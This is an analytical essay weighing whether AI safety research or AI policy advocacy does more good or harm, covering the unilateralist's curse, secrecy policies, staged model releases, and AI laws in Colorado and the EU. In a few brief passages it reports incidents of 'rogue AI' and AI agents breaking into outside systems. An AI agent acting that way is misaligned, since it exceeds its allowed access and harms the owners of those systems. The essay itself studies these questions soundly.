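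A year later, Leicht's predictions have a mixed record. More organised campaigning didn't turn the public against regulation, since the share of Americans wanting more of it rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. Hashim attributes much of the change in mood to incidents involving rogue AI, so the rise doesn't show that campaigning helped. The prediction about drift looks better. The populist groups talk mainly about who controls AI, and their money comes partly from unions and Democratic donors. But concern about catastrophe hasn't disappeared from popular politics. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

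### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Leicht links the danger experts face to research on the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. Radicals could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Several studies support the first possibility. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew in the 1960s as more militant groups emerged. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one, but only if the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than just making radical demands.

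A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. The climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest tactics, such as blocking roads and vandalism, reduced support for the movements that used them, largely because observers saw the protesters as immoral. Both results can be true if radical groups lose support while moderate groups gain it.

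Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only when people see the moderates as clearly separate. Friends of the Earth was decades old when Just Stop Oil appeared. AI safety groups are newer, less familiar and often dependent on the same few funders, so an opponent could more easily connect a policy institute to a protest. This is a plausible reason to expect a worse result for AI, but none of these studies tested it. They also measured public opinion, whereas expert advocates depend on a few hundred officials and legislative staff, who may react differently.

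### Did advocates cause the divide?

Opinions of some AI companies have also split by party. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Earlier evidence of a party split was weaker. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did, but the difference was smaller than on most issues. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded that AI had not yet become partisan.

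Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only one point. It is the company most closely associated with AI safety, and it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If voters saw safety itself as a Democratic cause, Anthropic should have been much more popular with Democrats than with Republicans, though some respondents may have known little about the company beyond its name. The pattern fits better with voters reacting to Trump's embrace of the industry, which Axios suggests may be reassuring Republicans.

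The timing also makes it less likely that the populist campaigns caused the divide. OpenAI's gap had opened by May 2026, months before Tomorrow Together announced its spending and Guardrails Alliance bought its first general-election advertisements. Those campaigns could still widen the divide before 2028.

Advocates who worked with the Biden administration bear some responsibility for the partisan divide, because putting their proposals in an executive order tied them to one president and made them easy to cancel. But they had few alternatives, since Congress wasn't passing AI laws. The change of president, the industry's closeness to Trump and the parties' existing disagreements about regulation would probably have produced much of the divide even without these advocates. So far, the parties have swapped places on whether to trust the government with AI, but most people in both still want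 more regulation. The first strong sign that this agreement was ending would be a sharp fall in Republican support for regulation, now 61%, once Democrats bring their own bills to a vote.

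## How researchers and advocates try to avoid doing harm

To avoid doing harm, researchers turn down some projects and jobs, keep some results secret and release some models in stages. Advocates try to be open about their aims, work with both political parties and have experts check their claims. All of these precautions have drawbacks, and only a few have had a real test.

### The unilateralist's curse

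Many of the precautions respond to the same problem. Suppose that ten groups could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%

With 20 groups, the chance rises to 88%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave this problem its name. It arises even when nobody is selfish or biased, because whoever makes the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In 1859 a wealthy grazier brought in a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

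A researcher with a risky result should find out whether other groups have found it too, and why they haven't published it. Campaigners also have reason to consult one another before a risky protest or a private approach to a senator, because other groups would share any damage.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If a good treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 65% chance of failing.

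Groups that know about the curse can allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out that a group's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others saw something wrong. In one of its examples, 15 groups each have a 75% chance of judging a paper correctly, and half of such papers are harmful. A group that allows for the curse should then publish a paper it likes only about 14.5% of the time. The example implies these error rates:

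| How the 15 groups decide | A harmful paper comes out | A useful paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgment | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the curse on its own | 43% | 18% |
| All follow a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting works far better than private caution, under which groups still publish many harmful papers and also withhold some useful ones. But voting helps this much only if the groups make independent mistakes. If all 15 groups rely on the same bad overhang argument, the vote will be wrong too.

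Critics object that people who defied their colleagues have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The 2016 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that deferring to others might not have made history go better, but suggests that we may remember the times defiance succeeded more easily than the times it failed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that concession as evidence against the whole proposal. The mathematics is a stronger reason for groups to ask for other opinions than to obey them.

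### Choosing projects and jobs

Researchers who believe in differential development try to choose projects that advance safety much more than capabilities. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wants a stricter standard. It thinks the case for work that advances capabilities should be overwhelming, not just convincing, because such work attracts money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it, and because one group can do it without anyone else's consent.

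Nobody can measure these effects before doing the work. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo complains that people could also justify a project by saying it would prevent an overhang or buy time for later research, which left plenty of room for self-deception. Comparing projects only by their ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress can mislead. One project might bring safeguards forward by a year and dangerous capabilities by a month, while another brings safeguards forward by a month and capabilities by a day. The second has the better ratio, but the first gains far more time.

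Once a project has produced a new safety benchmark, researchers can use Ren and colleagues' method to check whether it mostly ranks models by general capability. This takes little effort because it uses existing models, and it has exposed several misleading benchmarks. To check a training method, researchers need to test the same model before and after applying it.

Some people refuse or leave jobs at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who led the development of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. He thought the arguments that safety work at companies does more good than harm were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Refusing such a job can be expensive. One commenter on Ngo's essay estimated that a job advancing capabilities would pay ten times what they earned.

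The benefit of refusing a job at an AI company depends on who takes it instead. If the company finds an equally good replacement in a month, the refusal delays its work by a month at most, and the replacement may care less about safety. Refusing would matter more if many people with rare skills did it.

### Keeping results secret

In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on "infohazards", by which it meant information that could help others build powerful AI sooner. The policy sorts projects into three levels:

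- only people on a written list may know about a secret project;
- members of named groups, such as another safety organisation, may know about a private project;
- anyone may know about a public project.

At Conjecture, any project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Employees may not even reveal that the company is interested in using a published technique to train models faster, because this could draw attention to the technique. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job.

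The policy explains these restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even if each employee has a 99% chance, the chance that all of them do is only about 74%.

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy would slow its research, since people do better work when they can ask many others for advice. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on employees, because most of them socialised mainly with coworkers and talked about their projects. Two employees volunteered as confidants.

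Readers also objected that Connor Leahy, the chief executive, would be the only person who knew every secret, so he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. They added that consulting outsiders before publication could stretch a decision from days to months. Critics later complained that they couldn't properly judge Conjecture's main research plan because the company withheld the details.

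Conjecture's rules for releasing information can also cause the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's mistaken objection keeps harmless information secret. Everyone on a secret project has to agree before Conjecture may share it more widely. If ten people know about a harmless result and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, it stays secret about 65% of the time. One reader suggested a rule that would depend less on the size of the group.

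Conjecture appears to have kept to the policy at first. In a review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) said the policy bound all employees and would continue to apply. But it knew of only one other organisation that had adopted a similar one, and only privately. Conjecture also decided to publish its harmless work faster, because it had learned that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of useful knowledge.

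The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, decided in 2018 to keep most new results private by default. Two years later it said its main line of private research had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's secrecy kept anything dangerous from AI companies, or whether criticism from more people would have exposed the failure sooner.

Slightly better evidence comes from Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who knew that language models do better when they reason step by step. According to *What just happened?*, Janus knew this more than a year before the technique became mainstream but didn't publicise it widely, for fear of speeding up AI. This suggests that silence can delay an idea by months, at least when few people are looking for it.

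### Staged release

A developer can also give people access to a model in stages and look for misuse between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". This may be because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

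GPT-2 also illustrated the unilateralist's curse. Leahy, then a student, built a partial copy of the largest version and decided not to release it, but two recent graduates released their own copy in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

Leaks can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before letting them download it. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

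The most demanding test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations to find and fix flaws in important software, and set aside $100 million in credits for them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, despite the restrictions, a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan.

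Even so, defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Fixing flaws quickly was now harder for defenders than finding them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws Anthropic reported had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Some of this secrecy followed a software industry convention, described in Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix, so that users can update first.

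In June Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with risky uses such as cybersecurity blocked, according to Reuters' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). By September people could download the Zhipu model, which had similar hacking abilities. Defenders therefore had about five months' head start, and Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that some of them benefited. But every rival also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, so staged release offers much less protection against a race than against cyberattacks.

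Developers usually decide who gets early access to their models, which may discourage testers from criticising them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose the testers instead. Testers could then publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access.

### Precautions in advocacy

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* recommends that advocates who fear extinction tell lawmakers so. It suggests that a plan is bad if it would stop working once lawmakers read a newspaper article about the advocates' real aims. The author also thought advocates were underestimating politicians, since a researcher had already told Britain's House of Commons in January 2023 that AI might kill everyone.

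Honesty may lose advocates some support, because extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising the public in the study described earlier. But it doesn't seem to stop them getting meetings, since ControlAI has briefed more than 200 lawmakers while campaigning openly for its ban.

Advocates also take a risk when they keep quiet about their motives. One critic guesses, without much confidence, that behind-the-scenes policy work has done more harm than good so far. The critic thinks advocates who couldn't state their main concern mixed it with ordinary political disputes, as in Biden's executive order, and suffered setbacks when the government changed.

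Advocates can ask technical experts to check their claims. For example, a check removed the campaign page's doubtful prediction that criminals would use AI to shut down the internet. The post's author, who admitted to not being a cybersecurity expert, objected that software companies could use the same AI to find and fix their flaws first, and that criminals had little to gain from a shutdown. Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview later gave the objection some support.

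The post also recommends premortems, in which people imagine that a campaign has already failed and work out why. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the technique on 178 people who were assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. Premortems reduced their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did. The experiment didn't test whether premortems lead to better plans, and political campaigns can fail in ways that none of the participants would imagine.

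Winning support from both parties helps a law survive a change of government, but advocates may have to accept a weaker law to get that support. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 shows how much Republican allies can matter, though safety advocates may not have been the ones who won them over.

Leicht thinks moderate groups need to keep a visible distance from radical ones. They can try to do this by having different names, staff and funders. If a moderate group and a radical one share a funder, hiding that would be a mistake, because a journalist could expose the connection and make both look dishonest.

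Finally, advocates can ask for laws with review dates, so that legislators have to reconsider outdated rules. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them are riskier. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A pause on AI with a fixed expiry date could also cause the sudden jump that Belrose fears.

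### Ngo's norms of public accountability

Ngo doubts that technical criteria can protect people from self-deception, so he proposes rules of conduct for both researchers and advocates. One is that people should choose as though they were deciding for many others, partly because others will copy them. Someone following this rule would be less likely to join a harmful organisation in the hope of reducing its harm, or to justify racing "because we're the good guys".

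Researchers and advocates should also say publicly which beliefs an important decision depends on, and admit when those beliefs prove false or they change their minds. Ngo wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. The post on pause advocacy follows only part of this norm, since it announces its author's changed views without fully explaining them.

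Ngo's remaining test is whether people will give up money, prestige or power. He sees criticizing powerful people as better evidence of integrity than donating large sums to charity, and points to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor who committed fraud. Ngo wants people to consider how honestly others discuss their mistakes when deciding whom to work for, fund or support. He doesn't want a central body to enforce any of this.

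Jan Kulveit, whose research group kept quiet about ideas that could have advanced AI, thinks these norms reward the wrong people. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo for standing up to OpenAI, but Kokotajlo had an audience partly because he had worked there, and someone wise enough never to join would have found it harder to get noticed. Kulveit also thinks most people who resist strong incentives will eventually change their beliefs to fit them, so it would be better to change the incentives. Ngo answers that he mainly wants a few leaders to behave much better, which would make it easier for others to follow.

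Powerful people could also learn to fake candour, so a public list of beliefs is most useful when it includes something outsiders can check, such as a promise not to train a model more capable than any rival's.

### Which side has the better-tested safeguards?

Researchers have better evidence than advocates about how well their precautions work, mainly because of staged release. Developers have tried it on real models, and outsiders could see the leaks, the delays and at least some of the flaws that defenders fixed. Advocates' evidence consists of one changed web page, a laboratory experiment on premortems and some political results that many other causes could explain.

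But this advantage is limited, because staged release mostly guards against misuse, while critics of alignment research worry more that the research will speed up AI. To avoid that, researchers rely on secrecy and careful choice of projects, but they have tested these safeguards hardly any better than advocates have tested theirs.

Researchers and advocates could both do more to check whether their precautions work. A research group could keep a dated list of the results it withholds and publish each one after somebody else discovers it, which would show how much time secrecy gained. Before a campaign, advocates could write down how they expect lawmakers, companies and the other party to act, then later publish those predictions with what happened. These records would also make it harder to use caution as an excuse for doing nothing, because they would include the useful results a group had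 withheld and the campaigns it had abandoned.

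## Which side's mistakes are easier to notice and undo?

Even careful researchers and campaigners will sometimes do harm, so it matters how soon anyone notices and how much of the damage they can repair. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

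Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that would do little damage if they proved wrong. He asked how long it would take to discover a mistake, what the mistake would cost, and how much it would cost to correct. This made him wary of large projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power.

By that standard, a small experiment looks better than a national law. But a training method that the whole industry has adopted is hard to undo, like a nuclear power station.

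### Noticing a mistake

An experiment can show within days whether a training method makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, but not whether the method will bring powerful AI closer. More than five years after the 2017 paper on RLHF, Christiano and Habryka were still arguing about whether the method had that effect.

A safety project can have users, citations and funding, which are easy to count, and still make things worse. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls this problem "hidden failure". A company with a bad product loses customers, but a safety group gets no such signal when its work makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

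Advocates have the same problem. ControlAI can count the lawmakers it has briefed, and any campaign can see whether its bill passed, but they can't tell from either whether the risk fell. They also hear more about a law's costs than its benefits. Businesses can estimate their compliance costs before the law takes effect and pay lobbyists to complain about them, while nobody can identify a disaster the law prevented.

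Successful safety research might even delay the discovery of mistakes. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and is hurt worse. Similarly, a safeguard that prevents failures while AI is weak could postpone the first serious failure until AI is much more powerful.

This argument assumes that the fall is inevitable. It doesn't apply to a safeguard that keeps working, or to one that lasts until researchers find something better. But people learn from small accidents. OpenAI's pauses and California's new safety rules both followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. If agents had behaved well until they could do far more damage, there would have been no such warning.

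### Undoing a mistake

Nobody can withdraw a published method, because other developers have copies and a company that stops using it gives its rivals an advantage. A research group can easily change its mind before publication, just as legislators can before they pass a bill.

Legislators can also repeal a bill after passing it, but they often don't. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that voters in American states had approved or rejected since 1900 by margins of at most 2.5 percentage points. A policy that wins 51% of the vote is barely more popular than one that wins 49%, so any large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the result itself. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones.

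If those rates hold for good and bad policies alike, a good law that voters narrowly reject has nearly a 40% chance of being in place a century later, while a bad law they narrowly approve has just over a 20% chance of being gone. This supports critics who think advocates should worry more about passing a bad law than about failing to pass a good one.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters come to support a policy after it passes. The data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about the subject after the vote, so the policy stays whether or not they still want it.

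AI laws may not last as long, because policies that people could be expected to take more interest in after the vote were somewhat less persistent, and interest in AI is growing. The relevant period is also much shorter than a century. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, correcting a bad law won't do much good unless legislators do it within a year or two.

### AI laws that changed before they started

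Governments have revised several AI rules quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted about 15 months. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a home, and replaced it before it took effect.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators couldn't agree on changes in 2025 and only delayed the start to June. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a narrower replacement that takes effect in January 2027, so the original never will, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains.

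EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the new law removed, including the duty to take care to avoid discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's likely effects. People will still have a right to know when AI played a part in such a decision and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a slower timeline and asked Colorado to give companies at least twelve months to comply after it publishes the final rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

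The European Union also changed its AI Act before a major part of it applied. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, were due to start in August 2026. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported a proposal to delay them until December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, but also banned more kinds of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

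These cases show that legislators can change an AI law quickly, but not that they can learn from one, because in both places they acted before anyone had seen how the rules worked in practice. Nobody will find out whether Colorado's original duties would have reduced discrimination. The pressure to change the laws came partly from those who objected to the burden of complying, including Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Colorado in April with support from the Justice Department.

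Pressure of this kind can correct a law that is too strict, but companies have no reason to complain about one that is too weak, because complying costs them almost nothing. California did strengthen its rules, but only after the hacking incidents.

Keeping a decision easy to correct is also expensive. In *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, Croy (1996) objects to Collingridge's view because someone has to pay for the monitoring, the errors that still occur and the time it takes to fix them. Any company that prepared for Colorado's first law now has to prepare for a different one. On the research side, OpenAI uses a lot of computing power to monitor its own agents.

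### How large the harm is and how far it spreads

Most papers and campaigns change very little, but a few of each have large effects. ChatGPT's release may have brought powerful AI weeks or months closer, and a strong international agreement might remove much of the risk of an AI takeover. A badly designed agreement could presumably do harm on a similar scale.

A published method usually spreads further than a law. Developers anywhere can use it, including those with no interest in safety, and the people who bear any added risk have no say. A state law mainly affects companies that do business in that state. Other governments may copy a bad law, but each has to pass it first, which gives critics another chance to object. A global pause, however, would reach as far as any published method and affect every frontier developer at once.

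### Two break-even sums

The numbers in the next two examples are invented, but the examples show which inputs decide whether a project does good or harm.

Suppose a piece of alignment research makes powerful AI arrive w weeks sooner, and each lost week of preparation adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the research also cuts the risk directly by b points, the net change is

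0.02w − b

The research has to cut the risk by more than 0.08 points to do any good at w = 4, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT's release, and by more than 0.32 points at w = 16, the top of Habryka's. Research that cuts the risk by 0.2 points would break even at ten weeks, so it would be worthwhile on Christiano's figure and harmful on Habryka's.

The value of a week matters even more, because people disagree about it more. Matthew Barnett thought a year's pause might plausibly gain 0.7 points, which is about 0.013 points a week. Daniel Kokotajlo put the gain from a pause at the right moment at ten points or more, which is at least 0.19 points a week.

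| Risk added by each lost week | Cut in risk needed at w = 4 | Cut in risk needed at w = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 points | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.02 points | 0.08 points | 0.32 points |
| 0.19 points | 0.8 points | 3 points |

Kokotajlo's figure is for the best possible moment, so it probably overstates the harm of losing a week years earlier. If the overhang argument is right, losing an early week might do little harm, or research that speeds up AI could reduce the risk.

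For advocacy, suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of producing a law that cuts the risk by 2 points, and a 5% chance of producing a result that adds 3. Otherwise nothing changes. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by

0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.05 points

If the chance of the bad result is 10% instead, the campaign raises the risk by 0.10 points on average. Its average effect is zero when that chance is about 6.7%, less than two percentage points above the original guess. Political forecasts are rarely that precise, so campaigners in this position couldn't know whether they were lowering the risk.

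Making the campaign smaller doesn't help with this. If it had a tenth of the influence, both chances would shrink to a tenth, and so would the average effect. A campaign that was harmful on average would still be harmful, but less so.

Repeal could help, but only if legislators can tell good laws from bad ones. In the harmful version of the campaign, there is a 10% chance of a good law and a 10% chance of a bad one. If legislators repeal half of the bad laws before those laws do any damage, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.05 points on average. If they also repeal half of the good laws before those do any good, it raises the risk by 0.05 points. In Freitas-Groff's data, many policies remained in force, or remained unadopted, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently wanted. This suggests that the ability to repeal laws protects the public less than it seems to.

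### How the two sides depend on each other

The calculations so far treat research and advocacy as separate, but each affects how well the other works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls the technical and non-technical sides of managing AI risk "highly intertwined". Auditors need reliable tests, which researchers have to develop, and a law requiring audits gives companies a reason to pay for better tests.

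Competition can also cancel the benefit of safety research if no rule prevents it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which this happens. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and a breakthrough cuts the risk at that level to 5%. The company could keep the safer system, or it could try to beat its rivals by building a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 10%. Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as milder examples, in which people usually keep some of the benefit.

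A law that held the risk at 5% would preserve the full benefit of the breakthrough. Research can also help without a law if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't trade the extra safety for performance. In some versions of the model, the breakthrough raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied how safety research affects two competing companies' willingness to slow down. In their model, the companies face a possible disaster whenever AI's capabilities get ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady speed, g. A g of 1 would match the top speed of AI development. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves so that capabilities rise only as fast as safety does. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant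 whenever capabilities are ahead, both companies do better by pacing together than by racing together if

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × yearly growth in profits from racing

If racing would increase profits by 20% a year and g is 0.5, pacing is better for both when the yearly risk is above 10%. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, a risk above 2% is enough.

But each company may still race because it expects the other to, and Fudenberg and Koh found that even very fast safety progress doesn't rule this out. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable models, because one of them can build a lead before its rival responds. A disclosure rule could reduce that problem in a way that safety research alone couldn't. The model leaves out any speedup of AI from safety research. If that speedup were large, the top speed of development would rise too, and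 g would increase by less.

Some advocates are already asking for research that would make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter from September 2026 in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools pacing would need.

Whether regulation helps can also depend on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules for the second company alone can backfire. Suitable standards for both can produce more safety and better performance than no rules, because they commit each company to doing its share.

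Mistakes in research can also spread to law, where they can be harder to correct. Some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. While such a benchmark is only a research tool, another paper can expose the problem, as Ren and colleagues' paper did. If a law required companies to pass the benchmark, they could comply by training larger models, and legislators would have to amend the law to stop them.

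### Does doing both hedge the risk?

A funder who can't tell which side does more good might divide the money between them. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* argues that a combination of projects can look good on every view a person finds plausible, even if each project looks harmful on one of them. Suppose the funder takes seriously both the view that faster AI is the main danger and the overhang argument that a pause would lead to a dangerous jump. The effects in this table are invented.

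| Use of the money | If faster AI is the main danger | If the overhang argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| All on alignment research | Risk rises by 1 point | Risk falls by 2 points |
| All on a campaign for a pause | Risk falls by 2 points | Risk rises by 1 point |
| Half on each | Risk falls by 0.5 points | Risk falls by 0.5 points |

Here the funder can expect to do good by splitting the money, without deciding which view is right. This works because the two projects go wrong in opposite circumstances, and each does more good when it goes right than harm when it goes wrong. If each project could instead do 2 points of harm but only 1 point of good, splitting the money would raise the risk by 0.5 points on both views.

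Research and advocacy are most likely to offset each other's mistakes when those mistakes affect the speed of AI development, since research may accelerate it and a pause would delay it. But both could concentrate power. Alignment methods make AI more obedient to whoever controls it, and strict licensing could leave that control with a few companies or officials. Someone who mainly fears tyranny would expect these two efforts to do more harm together than separately. Pairing alignment research with disclosure rules would carry less of this risk, because such rules don't limit who may build AI.

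Adding a second project is also different from dividing a fixed budget. If a research project and a campaign each have an independent 20% chance of doing harm, the chance that both do harm is 4%, but the chance that at least one does is 36%. When one organisation runs both, a failure in one can damage the other, as when a discredited campaign makes officials distrust the organisation's research. Running them in separate organisations can limit that damage, and because the field already does both kinds of work, no single group has to do both.
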